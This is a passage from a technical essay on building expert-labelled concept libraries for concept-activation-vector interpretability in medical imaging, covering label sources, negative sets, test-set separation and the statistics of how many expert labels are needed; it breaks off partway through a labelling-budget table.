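Collections such as Broden and CUB cover many concepts partly because most people can recognise a toilet or a striped wing in a photograph. Far fewer can tell a typical pigment network from an atypical one in a close-up of a mole. A team explaining a melanoma classifier therefore needs dermatologists to help build its concept library, the labelled inputs from which the team draws probe sets and tests. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* describes the need for detailed annotation as a key challenge for concept bottleneck models in medical imaging.

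The labeling work grows with the number of concepts as well as the number of images. For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a dermatologist labeled 3,886 photographs of skin disease for 48 concepts, which comes to 186,528 yes-or-no decisions. At one minute per photograph, a single reading would take about 65 hours, and a second opinion would double that. Only another expert can check a label such as "irregular streaks", because no laboratory test can settle it the way a biopsy can settle whether a lesion is malignant.

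### Choosing and defining the concepts

Dermatologists already share a vocabulary for the size, shape, colour and texture of a lesion. Two of them, with five and six years of experience, used a standard textbook to help draw up SkinCon's list of concepts, and both had to approve every term. They did this before reviewing the images, which kept them from choosing terms that happened to suit the collection but also left some terms that rarely apply. In the larger part of SkinCon, which has 3,230 images, only 22 of the 48 concepts have at least 50 examples. A trial reading of 300 images would reveal most of the rare terms early, since a concept that occurs 50 times in 3,230 images would occur only about five times in 300.

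The list should also include features that a classifier might use even though no doctor would. Nicolson and colleagues could label dark corners, dark borders and rulers themselves because the definitions of these features need no medical judgement. "Dark corners" means that a circular aperture has left the corners of the picture black. Having laypeople label such concepts saves expert time for the others.

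Medical terms are harder to apply precisely. SkinCon gave its labeller no detailed definitions because dermatologists learn the terms in training. But that training prepares them to use the terms on patients. For example, a plaque is a raised lesion more than 1 cm across and less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. A doctor can feel a lesion's height on a patient but has to guess it from a photograph taken from above.

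Other definitions don't set a clear boundary. Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, summarise the seven-point checklist, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. In their summary, a typical pigment network is symmetrical and consistent, while an atypical one varies in colour, thickness and spacing. This definition gives no threshold for how much variation makes a network atypical, and experts are most likely to disagree about cases near that boundary. Example pictures from both sides of the boundary would help, as would an "unclear" option, which keeps doubtful cases out of both halves of the probe set.

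### What the expert-labelled collections contain

Daneshjou and colleagues compare SkinCon with three older medical collections:

| Collection | Size | Concepts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 images | 7 | Melanoma |
| Derm7pt | 1,011 images | 7 | Melanoma |
| SkinCon | 3,886 images | 48 | Skin disease in general |
| OAI | More than 36,000 observations of over 4,000 patients | 18, on a subset only | Osteoarthritis of the knee |

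Even the larger collections can have few examples of a particular concept. Derm7pt records different forms of some signs, such as regular and irregular streaks. Schwinghammer and colleagues count 392 images with irregular dots and globules but only 96 with regular streaks. They trained linear classifiers to recognise eight such concepts from the activations of 48 networks. The average F1 score was 0.705, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.510 for their classifiers for random labels. Expert labels therefore don't guarantee a good CAV, though this result alone doesn't show whether the problem was the labels, the networks or the small number of examples.

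For SkinCon, one dermatologist with six years of experience did the main labelling, and others checked parts of it. One checker reviewed 323 images with the labels in view and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 concepts on them, or 97.6%. This check can catch concepts ticked by mistake, but it isn't designed to find missed ones. Two more dermatologists therefore labelled up to 956 images independently, and their labels agreed with SkinCon's 94% of the time.

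The 94% figure may overstate how well the two experts agreed. The 323 images had 1,082 labels, or about 3.3 each, so roughly 93% of the 48 boxes per image were empty. If the 94% counts every box, a checker who ticked nothing would have scored almost as high. It would be more useful to report, for each concept, such as "ulcer", how often the second expert ticked it when the first one had.

### Searching for examples by name

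The quickest way to get positive examples of a concept is to type its name into an image search engine, as the TCAV paper did to collect thirty pictures per concept. However, pictures published under the same name tend to have more in common than the concept. For a skin disease, they are likely to be textbook cases from a few sources.

One of SkinCon's two image sources, scraped from two online atlases of skin disease, shows the kinds of errors that can occur. It included pictures that showed no skin, which Daneshjou and colleagues had to filter out. They counted 1,738 images of white skin and 467 of dark brown or black skin in the sample. Redness looks different on dark skin, so a CAV for redness built from these pictures might work only for some patients.

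A search for a word can also return the wrong meaning. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, deal with this by starting from a knowledge graph, a database that links things by relations such as "is a kind of". They mainly use WordNet, which has over 100,000 entries maintained by language experts, and Wikidata, a collaborative database of over 100 million items.

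If a user asks for "house", the system offers several meanings: a building, a television drama, a genre of dance music and the lower chamber of the US Congress. The user picks one and gets example pictures. If the examples are too narrow or too broad, the user can move up a level to "building" or down to "cottage" or "tree house". The user can also add several sub-concepts to make the examples more varied. The system uses each choice's unique identifier to fetch pictures from Wikimedia Commons, an archive of over 100 million media files.

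Tětková and colleagues report that CAVs from these examples were accurate and robust, and that the CAVs for a concept and its sub-concepts were similar. They prefer curated graphs to asking a language model for concepts, because a graph returns the same results each time. But a graph records how things are related, not what each picture shows, so a photograph filed under a famous house may show its kitchen or its owner. They suggest specialised graphs for medicine, which could define "irregular streaks" and relate it to other signs. An expert must still have filed pictures of irregular streaks under that entry.

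### One set of labels for a whole class

The cheapest proxy label is a rule that gives every member of a class the same concepts. An entomologist who says that bumble bees have fuzzy bodies has labelled every photograph of a bumble bee at once. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, used such labels to test FLUENT, a method that explains a picture by choosing among rules written by experts. Their benchmark has 600 field photographs, 200 for each of three groups of bees:

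| Group | Concepts that count as present in every photograph |
|---|---|
| Bumble bee | Fuzzy body |
| Green metallic sweat bee | Pollen on the hind legs, green head and thorax |
| Hairy leg bee | Fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs |

FLUENT combines the classifier's label for a photograph with the answers of four concept detectors, giving more weight to those that make fewer mistakes, and picks the rule with the most support. Each group has one rule, and when Mirhaji and colleagues tried 12 pretrained networks, the chosen rule matched it for 43.8% to 98.2% of the photographs.

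These figures don't measure how well FLUENT recognises concepts, because nobody verified which concepts are visible in each photograph. A sweat bee carries no pollen before it visits a flower, and its hind legs may be out of view. A detector that correctly finds no pollen in such a photograph makes the expected rule less likely, so the benchmark can penalise FLUENT for a correct result.

A method can also score well on the benchmark while ignoring the concepts. Since each group has only one rule, the method could look up the rule for the classifier's label. With the network ConvNeXt V2-L, the lookup would have matched 99.7% of the time, because the classifier named the right group that often. FLUENT matched 85.8% of the time. The lookup would have beaten FLUENT for all 12 networks, by between 1.5 and 21.8 percentage points. Mirhaji and colleagues describe their figures as agreement with class-derived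 templates, and the 98.2% measures no more than that.

Class-wide labels are still useful for concepts that neither vary within a class nor get hidden, so a green head is a safer choice than pollen. An expert could quickly test these labels by counting how often each concept is visible in 50 photographs per group, then drop the class-wide label where the count is low.

In medicine, the equivalent rule would label every melanoma "irregular". This would be worse than the bee labels because the concept and the diagnosis would be the same. A CAV trained on those labels would point towards "melanoma", so its TCAV score for the melanoma class would inevitably be high.

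### Pictures made to order

A program that draws a picture can record exactly what it drew. Mirhaji and colleagues also built a synthetic benchmark this way, with 16 abstract patterns on a tiled background. Each of its three classes has two rules, so knowing the class isn't enough to identify the right rule.

Testing on synthetic pictures revealed a difference that the bee photographs could have hidden. Two versions of ConvNeXt V2-L both classified more than 94% of the synthetic pictures correctly. With one version, FLUENT chose the right rule for 93.7% of the pictures, and its concept detectors were right 93.3% of the time on average. With the other, the figures were 54.0% and 56.9%. The synthetic labels are reliable, but the patterns look nothing like a bee's legs, and Mirhaji and colleagues did not rule out that the networks used the background.

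An image generator could draw a more realistic mole "with irregular streaks", but the image's label would only record what someone requested. The generator may omit the streaks, as GPT-4o did with some of the concepts in LIBERTy's texts, or add an uneven border that often goes with them. A dermatologist would therefore have to check generated moles, just like edited ones.

### Labels from models that have read the captions

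Medical journals and textbooks contain many pictures whose captions mention the signs they show. MONET, a model from 2024, was trained to match such pictures with their text. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, it was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from textbooks and PubMed, a database of medical literature. The training aligned the list of numbers representing each image with the list representing a clinically meaningful description. To find positives for "ulcer", a user can compare every unlabelled photograph with the word and keep the closest matches. DermLIP, a later model, works in much the same way but uses a text encoder already trained on biomedical writing.

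The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that dermatologists confirmed MONET can label concepts accurately, and that it did better than models trained on labelled clinical images. That would make it the most attractive of the sources that need little expert labelling for skin disease, since it can cover a new concept without new expert labels. However, a library needs every concept to be right, and this overall result doesn't show which ones MONET gets wrong.

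Caption writers mention the signs they want to point out and seldom list those that are missing, so a caption without the word "ulcer" is weak evidence that there is no ulcer. They also tend to name the disease, so a model could learn to associate "irregular streaks" with pictures that look like melanoma, whether or not they have streaks. To test for this, an expert could label a few benign moles with irregular streaks and a few melanomas without them, and check whether the model responds to the streaks or to the disease.

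It is safer to let such a model find candidates and have the expert confirm them. If a concept occurs in 50 of 3,230 images, an expert has to look at about 65 random images on average to find one example, but only two of the model's top matches if half of those are right. The examples are still biased because the expert sees only the kinds of ulcer that the model can recognise, so some images should be drawn at random.

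### Making a few labels go further

Another approach spreads a small number of expert labels to similar images. The program turns every image into a list of activations and gives each labelled image's nearest neighbours the same label. It may then repeat the process from the newly labelled images. This works when images with the same concept have similar activations.

Often, images lie close together for reasons unrelated to the concept. Two photographs from the same camera may be neighbours because of their colours, and the label "irregular streaks" will then spread among one hospital's images but not to another's. Spreading also multiplies the expert's mistakes. If an expert labels 20 images and each label spreads to ten neighbours, one mistake adds ten wrong labels to the library. The team can estimate how often spread labels are wrong by hiding some of the expert labels, spreading the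 rest and counting how many of the hidden ones the program gets right. The hidden labels should come from different patients than the rest and, if possible, from a different camera.

In active learning, a program chooses which images the expert labels next, instead of guessing the labels itself. The team trains a concept detector on the labels it has, uses it to score the unlabelled images, and shows the expert those with a probability near one half. Labels for the other images would probably improve the detector less, because its predictions for them are already confident. The team retrains the detector after each batch.

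The images scored near one half may be ones that nobody can judge, such as blurred pictures or networks on the border between typical and atypical. If so, the expert spends the hour producing doubtful labels. The method also misses unusual forms of a concept that the detector confidently rejects, because it never selects them for labelling.

The images chosen for the expert to label also don't represent the collection. Suppose 10% of all images show the concept but half of the chosen ones do. Estimating the concept's frequency from the expert's answers would give 50%, and measuring the detector's accuracy on those images would test it on the hardest cases. The test images therefore have to come from a random sample, even when the training images don't.

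### Absence needs an expert too

Random pictures make good negatives for an everyday concept such as stripes because few of them show it. A random picture of a mole is much more likely to show the dermatological concept being tested. In Derm7pt, 392 of 1,011 images have irregular dots and globules. If random negatives have them equally often, 39% of the negatives are mislabeled. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, even a perfect detector would then score only 81% accuracy, because its output would match the labels of all the positives but 61% of the negatives.

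This may be one reason the medical CAVs of Nicolson and colleagues were so inaccurate with random negatives, but it can't be the only one. In Derm7pt, experts have marked each sign as typical or regular, atypical or irregular, or absent, so the team could use images marked "absent" as negatives instead. With 70 images per concept, these CAVs were more accurate, but the CAVs for opposite signs were similar. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the CAV for irregular blood vessels, and zero or less to those for every other concept.

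A small example shows how sharing the same negatives could have this effect. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if blood vessels are visible, and the second is 1 if they are irregular. Regular vessels then give (1, 0), irregular vessels (1, 1) and no vessels (0, 0). As a simple stand-in for a CAV, take the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives:

| Negatives | CAV for "regular" | CAV for "irregular" | Similarity |
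|---|---|---|---|
| No vessels | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Equal mix of all three | (0.33, −0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | −0.32 |
| The opposite form | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | −1 |

With "no vessels" as negatives, the CAV for "regular" captures only whether vessels are visible. If the classifier treats any visible vessels as a sign of melanoma, "regular" will get a high TCAV score for melanoma, even though regularity does not affect the classifier's prediction. Using "irregular" as negatives instead makes the CAV capture regularity alone. The right negatives depend on the question, so a report of a TCAV score should state which ones the analyst used.

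A library should record "absent" as a separate label from "nobody looked". In SkinCon, dermatologists tick the concepts that are present, so an empty box could mean that the dermatologist saw no ulcer or that she overlooked a small one. Confirming an absence can also take longer than confirming a presence, because she has to search the whole lesion to rule out streaks but can stop once she finds a clear one.

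### Balancing polyps and instruments

Negatives that lack the concept can still differ from the positives in other ways. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) took care to prevent this in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*. They used two concepts, polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) and medical instruments, to explain a network that classifies pictures from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. A doctor may have an instrument in view while dealing with a polyp, so a carelessly chosen probe set for polyps could produce a CAV for instruments.

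For each concept, they made 20 pairs of positive and negative sets. Each set had 45 pictures, which they drew at random from three public collections and inspected by hand. They also fixed how many pictures in each set showed the other concept. For polyps, the two sets of a pair looked like this:

| Set | With an instrument | Without an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 20 | 25 |
| No polyp | 20 | 25 |

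A detector that labelled every instrument as a polyp would get 45 of these 90 pictures right, no better than guessing. If 40 of the positives and 5 of the negatives had shown an instrument, it would have got 80 right, and the linear classifier behind the CAV could have relied on instruments. The probe sets for instruments were balanced for polyps in the same way.

The results looked convincing. Polyps had a TCAV score of 1 for the abnormal class with all 20 pairs, and 0 for the normal class. Instruments had no significant score for either class, which made sense to the team because instruments appear in both classes.

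A different method, Concept Relevance Propagation, cast doubt on the second result. It traces how much a single channel of a layer contributes to the output, and it suggested that instruments made the network more likely to predict "normal". Storås and colleagues tested this by cutting instruments out of some pictures and pasting them into others. Accuracy on abnormal pictures fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal pictures rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. They concluded that TCAV had missed an important concept, possibly because the linear classifier found a skewed direction.

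The pasting test isn't conclusive, because a pasted instrument can cover the polyp, which would also make abnormal pictures look normal and leave normal ones almost unchanged. Pasting healthy tissue of the same shape into the same place would distinguish the effect of the instrument from the effect of covering the polyp. Still, two methods pointed to instruments, and TCAV's null result is hard to defend without that control.

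The choice of concept may also have contributed. The pasted objects were insertion tubes, and the team found that the network responded differently to different instruments. It associated those marked with the number 20 with the abnormal class, while for bright white ones, the channels that mattered most did not represent instruments. A single "instrument" concept combines these cases, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. An endoscopist would be unlikely to separate instruments by colour or printed number, but the network apparently made a similar distinction. Concepts that turn out to be too broad should go back to the first step to be redefined.

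Balancing also needs labels for both concepts on every picture. Two concepts have four combinations to balance, but 12 have 4,096, far more than the number of images in Derm7pt. So in practice, a team can balance only the pairs it has reason to worry about, such as those that occur together most often or that a classifier could easily confuse.

Position is one of the few things that a team can balance without more expert labels. In the melanoma test, the CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues flipped the probe images at random, horizontally or vertically, which made the CAV more accurate. No expert had to look at the flipped images, since flipping a picture doesn't change whether it has a dark border.

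### Keeping the test set apart

The last part of a library is a set of images not used to train the classifier, the CAVs or anything else that goes into the explanation. Overlap is easy to miss when public collections share images. Daneshjou and colleagues explained DeepDerm, a skin cancer classifier whose training images overlapped with the source of most SkinCon images, so they ran all their tests on the other 656, which come from an independent collection. These are split almost evenly among light, medium and dark skin (208, 241 and 207), so a failure on one of these groups would be visible.

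The bee benchmark shows how data sets can overlap. All 600 test photographs also appear in the data from which FLUENT estimated how often the classifier errs. For 447 of them, judging by the file names, the classifier's training data seems to include another view from the same observation. Of the 577 entries for testing the concept detectors, 21 duplicate a training image for the same concept. Mirhaji and colleagues report these overlaps and note that a search for identical files misses crops and other versions of the same picture. For a medical library, the safest rule is to keep all pictures of one patient on the same side of the split.

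Testing a CAV on separate images is not enough if one model labels both the training and test images. Suppose a model like MONET labels 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show ulcers according to a dermatologist. The model finds 80 ulcers but also labels 40 scabs as ulcers. A CAV trained on these labels will represent "ulcer or scab". It may look perfect on new photographs labelled by the same model, but the dermatologist's labels would show that a third of its detections are scabs and that it misses one ulcer in five.

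The test is fully circular when the same model provides both the labels and the explanation. Tětková and colleagues note that some concept bottleneck models use CLIP, a general model for matching images and text, in place of labelled examples. If CLIP also labels the library used to test such an explanation, a high score would show only that CLIP is consistent with itself. The test is partly circular when a team spreads expert labels to other images using the activations of the classifier it wants to explain. Images with similar activations then get the same label, which makes the concept look better encoded than it is. In the bee benchmark, the class-wide labels supplied both the correct answers and FLUENT's estimate of how common each concept is.

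Using a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. MONET and DermLIP may make the same ones because both learnt from medical writing. A dermatologist can provide an independent check by labelling a random sample of photographs without seeing the model's answers. The sample has to include photographs in which the model found nothing. In the example above, a dermatologist who reviewed only the 120 detections would find the 40 scabs but none of the 20 missed ulcers.

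## How many expert labels are needed, and where should they go?

Expert labels serve three purposes, and the number needed is counted in a different unit for each. They provide examples for learning a CAV, where the unit is an independent example of the concept. They show how far a team can trust cheaper proxy labels, where the unit is a randomly chosen image that the expert has checked. They also help build the known cases for testing an explanation method, where the unit is a case in which testers know whether a classifier uses a concept.

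### Examples for a CAV

Sources differ on how many positives to use. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, and PAIR's rule of thumb is at least 15. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60, because CAV accuracy stayed high beyond that number in three networks trained on ImageNet. The experiment increased the positives and the random negatives together, so it doesn't show which mattered. The number also may not carry over to medicine. On chest X-rays, with concepts that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, the paper's CAVs averaged only 72% accuracy.

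*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) compares 10, 20 and 50 images per concept. The average importance scores were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115, which shows no trend. The paper uses 20 to keep more concepts, since 82 concepts had at least 10 images, 63 had at least 20 and 43 had at least 50. But a stable average doesn't show that 10 images are enough for any single concept, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

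It is more useful to know how much a CAV would change if the analyst had drawn different examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) works this out for the random negatives, keeping the positives fixed while the number of negatives, N, grows. If the negatives surround the average positive in activation space, the CAV settles on a fixed direction and its variance (summed over its entries) falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many negatives should cut the variance to a tenth.

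That result describes very large N. For realistic numbers, the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to one layer of a ResNet-50 are a better guide. They imply the following variances:

| How the CAV is computed | 30 negatives | 300 negatives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of positives minus average of negatives | 0.25 | 0.03 | 86% |
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.13 | 65% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.50 | 15% |

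The support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, hardly benefits from more negatives here. One likely reason is that its training is itself random. Schmalwasser and colleagues saw a similar instability. When they kept the 60 positives fixed and changed only the negatives, the support vector machine's CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. Their method, which points the CAV from the average of all examples to the average positive, reached 0.60 to 0.83.

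A stable CAV doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score. Suppose the estimated derivative for one input varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of negatives. If the true value is 0.1, the estimate is positive 71% of the time with 30 negatives and 96% of the time with 300. If the true value is zero, the estimate is positive half the time for any N. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores often stopped falling as N grew, and they attribute this to inputs whose derivative is close to zero. They recommend splitting the available negatives among many runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

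*α-TCAV* disputes this advice. Splitting the examples leaves fewer for each run, which makes each CAV noisier and loses part of the gain from averaging. If a smooth curve replaces the count of signs, a single CAV trained on all the examples can match the average of the split runs with no more variance, at least when the CAVs are normally distributed. The two recommendations are compatible because the first applies to the original score and the second to the smoothed one, but neither makes up for a shortage of positive examples.

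### More runs are not more evidence

An analyst who repeats TCAV 500 times with new negatives has 500 runs but still only one set of positives. The effect is easy to calculate for a CAV that is the average positive minus the average negative. Suppose each activation has a variance of 1 in both groups. With M positives, N negatives per run and s runs that share their positives, the variance of each entry of the average CAV is

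1/M + 1/(sN)

| Positives | Runs with 30 negatives each | Part due to positives | Part due to negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 500 | 0.033 | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| 60 | 500 | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |

Averaging the CAVs from 500 runs instead of using one run halves the variance of each entry. After that, only more positives can lower it. The remaining error comes from the 30 positives that every run shares, so a t-test over the runs misses it. The scatter between the 500 runs implies a standard error of 0.008 for an entry of the averaged CAV, but the true figure is 0.18, about 22 times as large. TCAV averages scores rather than CAVs, but the shared positives still tilt the CAV the same way in every run.

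A bootstrap gives a more realistic estimate of how much a score would change with different examples. For each run, the analyst draws 30 positives from the 30 available, allowing repeats, along with new negatives. The standard deviation of the scores across runs is the estimate. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs would repeat the earlier mistake.

Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positive examples. More positives made the CAVs and the derivatives more stable for images, text and tables, though the TCAV scores were less predictable. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

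If 30 photographs show ten patients three times each, and pictures of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 independent pictures. It is therefore better to have the expert label one picture from each of 30 patients.

### A bound with narrow conditions

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, offer what looks like a direct answer to the question of numbers. They propose to measure a concept's importance by its average value among the inputs that the classifier puts in a class. According to their theorem, this measure differs from a version of TCAV by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, given at least

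2 ln(1/δ) / ε²

labelled examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2 × 3.00 / 0.01, or about 600. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to about 2,400.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The analysis uses the network's last layer, where the class score is a linear function of the activations.
- Every input's list of activations has length one.
- The direction of the concept is already known.
- TCAV means the average derivative, not the share of positive derivatives.
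- The classifier's threshold for the class is at least 1 − ε²/8.

With ε = 0.1, the last condition means a threshold of 0.99875, so the classifier may assign an input to the class only if the input's activations point within about three degrees of the class's direction. Activations from different zebra photographs are unlikely to align that closely.

The theorem takes the concept's direction as given, so 600 is not the number of examples needed to learn a CAV. The formula has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent values between −1 and 1 that one has to average to get close to their true mean. The formula can help plan how many images to label to estimate how common a concept is in a class. But a concept can be common in a class without the classifier using it, as grass may be in pictures of zebras.

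### Agreement beyond chance

When an expert checks a random sample of proxy labels, some of the agreement is due to chance, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each used every answer as often as they actually did but assigned the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

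*ROCOv2* (Rückert, Bloch and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels of a large collection of radiology images against a radiologist's. Annotators had labelled part of the collection by hand, trained models to sort the rest and corrected the models' mistakes. The radiologist then labelled about 400 images for each kind of label, following the same guidelines as the annotators.

| Label | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa (95% interval) |
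|---|---|---|---|
| Type of image, such as CT or ultrasound | 94.5% | 23.5% | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.96) |
| Body region in an X-ray | 90.8% | 19.1% | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92) |
| Direction of an X-ray | 66.2% | 23.6% | 0.56 (0.50 to 0.62) |

For the type of image, kappa is (0.945 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235) = 0.93. Non-experts did well on two kinds of label and poorly on the third, which the team describes as experimental. Even the best result has gaps, because the sample contained only two images from positron emission tomography and so provides almost no information about that type.

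The 94% agreement between dermatologists on SkinCon looks weaker by this measure. If that figure counts every box and both sets of labels tick about 7% of them, chance alone would produce 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.54. That would be no better than the kappa for X-ray directions, although SkinCon's raw agreement is 28 points higher.

A single kappa for all concepts can also be misleading, because errors vary from concept to concept. In *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 label 7,450 hospital notes for 254 concepts, which produced almost 1.9 million labels. For ten of the concepts, they checked GPT-4's labels against their own reading of 20 notes per concept. The overall F1 score was 0.84, but it was 0.47 for "forgetfulness" and 1.0 for "substance dependence"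 and "a loss of libido".

Doctors often write down whether a patient drinks or smokes, but forgetfulness has to be inferred. For example, GPT-4 inferred it when a patient didn't know her home medications. The two perfect scores may also be less impressive than they look. If hardly any of the 20 notes mentioned libido, a model that always answered "no" would have scored about as well.

Twenty notes are enough to reveal a large difference between two concepts but not to measure either concept's error rate precisely. GPT-4 labeled forgetfulness correctly in 10 of 20 notes, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 30% to 70%. Even 20 correct labels out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4, but a better average wouldn't show which concepts they still get wrong. The 244 unchecked concepts would each need their own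 check, whichever model is used.

### Correcting a model's labels with 200 checks

Kappa only measures agreement, so it doesn't correct an average calculated from a model's labels for the whole library. Prediction-powered inference corrects that average by using a small random sample of expert labels to estimate how far off it is.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 images as showing a concept. An expert checks 200 of them at random and finds 16 false positives and 4 false negatives. The corrected share is

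0.30 + (4 − 16) / 200 = 0.24

We can find the uncertainty by counting each false negative as 1, each false positive as −1 and each correct label as 0. These 200 numbers have an average of −0.06 and a variance of 20/200 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error of the correction is √(0.0964 / 200) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The model's own share adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on 10,000 images.

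If the team had used only the expert's 200 labels, the standard error would have been √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200), or 3.0 points, and reducing it to 2.2 would have taken about 370 expert labels. With the model alone, the team would have reported 30% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which looks very precise but is six points too high according to the corrected estimate.

Choosing the images more carefully improves the result further. Suppose the model had marked 60 of the 200 images, and 16 of those (27%) were wrong, compared with 4 of the 140 unmarked ones (3%). An extra label is most informative on a marked image. If the expert checks 100 marked and 100 unmarked images, and the team weights the two error rates by 30% and 70%, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points without any extra labels.

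The same correction works for other averages, such as the accuracy of a CAV's linear classifier on images with proxy labels. It requires the checked images to be a random sample of the library, or of known parts of it, so checks from one hospital can't correct a model's labels for images from another.

The method can also make the estimate less precise when a concept is rare. If 2% of images show the concept and the model mislabels 4% of images, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points with 200 expert labels, compared with 1.0 points using the expert labels alone. Weighted versions of the method avoid this by relying less on a poor model.

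Correcting the average does not correct the individual labels, so in the example, about 27% of a probe set drawn from the marked images would still be false positives. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If the false positives are a random selection of images without the concept, the average of the marked images moves 27% of the way towards the average negative. The difference between the two averages gets shorter but keeps its direction, so the CAV is noisier but not biased. Roughly 56 unchecked positives would then estimate that direction as precisely as 30 confirmed ones, if the number of negatives increased in proportion.

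If the false positives share a feature, such as the scabs in the earlier ulcer example, the CAV shifts towards that feature no matter how many images the team adds. The expert should record what the false positives show as well as how many there are. The expert would have to check about 41 marked images to confirm 30 positives.

### When the experts disagree

So far the expert's label has counted as the right answer. Rückert and colleagues had one radiologist, and some of the disagreement between the radiologist and the annotators probably came from images with barely visible traces of contrast agent. The annotators called these angiograms (pictures of blood vessels), while the radiologist seems to have been more cautious and called them X-rays. A second radiologist might have agreed with the annotators.

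At least two experts need to label the same images to show how much agreement is possible. If two experts each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the images. A proxy label that matches one expert 82% of the time may then be as good as another expert, and even a perfect proxy would match only 90% of the time.

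If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. Collecting three labels per image is worthwhile for test images, because a wrong label there counts as an error of the method under test. It is less worthwhile for the positives in a probe set, because labelling three times as many images once each usually improves the CAV more.

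Voting doesn't help if two dermatologists consistently draw the line between typical and atypical pigment networks in different places. If one labels 24% of the networks atypical and the other 30%, the 6-point gap is larger than the standard error of 2.2 points, which accounts only for which images were sampled. The team should then run the whole analysis once with each expert's labels. If "atypical network" has a significant TCAV score with one set of labels but not the other, the result depends on the expert's definition, and the report should give both results.

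### Twenty known cases are only twenty

Each known case for judging an explanation method is one concept in one classifier. Testers run the method on every case and count how many of its verdicts are right.

Suppose 18 of 20 are right. The usual formula for a 95% interval, 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p for the share of correct verdicts, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, its limits are

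[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 correct verdicts out of 20, the interval is about 70% to 97%, whether each case contains 100 images or 10,000. More images make each verdict more reliable, but we can't learn from them how the method would do on the next classifier. The caption test of Kim and colleagues used four networks. If each network counts as one case, even four correct verdicts would leave an interval of 51% to 100%.

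An overall rate also may not show how often the method makes the kind of error that matters most. Suppose the classifiers use the concept in ten of the 20 cases, and the method recognises all ten. Both mistakes are then false alarms, in two of the ten cases where the classifier ignores the concept. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 6% to 51%, so the test can't rule out a rate of 50%.

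Cases from the same classifier are rarely independent, because a poorly chosen layer or an accident of training can affect the results for all its concepts. If the 20 cases are four concepts in each of five classifiers, and results within a classifier have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent cases. The interval then widens to about 56% to 98%. Testing one concept in each of 20 classifiers would be much better.

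Comparing two methods takes more cases than people often expect. Suppose one method gets 18 of 20 cases right and another gets 15 of the same 20. Only the cases where exactly one method is right help to choose between them. If the first alone is right in four cases and the second alone in one, the result is about as surprising as getting at least four heads or at least four tails in five coin tosses, which happens 37.5% of the time. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within about five points takes around 140 independent cases.

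The number of test cases depends more on computing time than on experts, because planted signals need no expert and a team can run the same expert-checked pairs of edited pictures through any number of classifiers. But a fault in a pair affects every case that uses it. For example, if removing a pigment network also blurs the border of the mole, every classifier that relies on the border will seem to use the network.

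### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose two dermatologists can make 2,400 judgements between them, each about one concept in one image or edited pair. At one a minute, that is 40 hours of work. With five concepts, there are 480 judgements for each, which the team might divide like this:

| Task | Judgements per concept |
|---|---|
| Both experts label the same 40 images | 80 |
| Check 100 images that the model marked and 100 that it did not | 200 |
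| Label random images of other patients to test the CAV | 100 |
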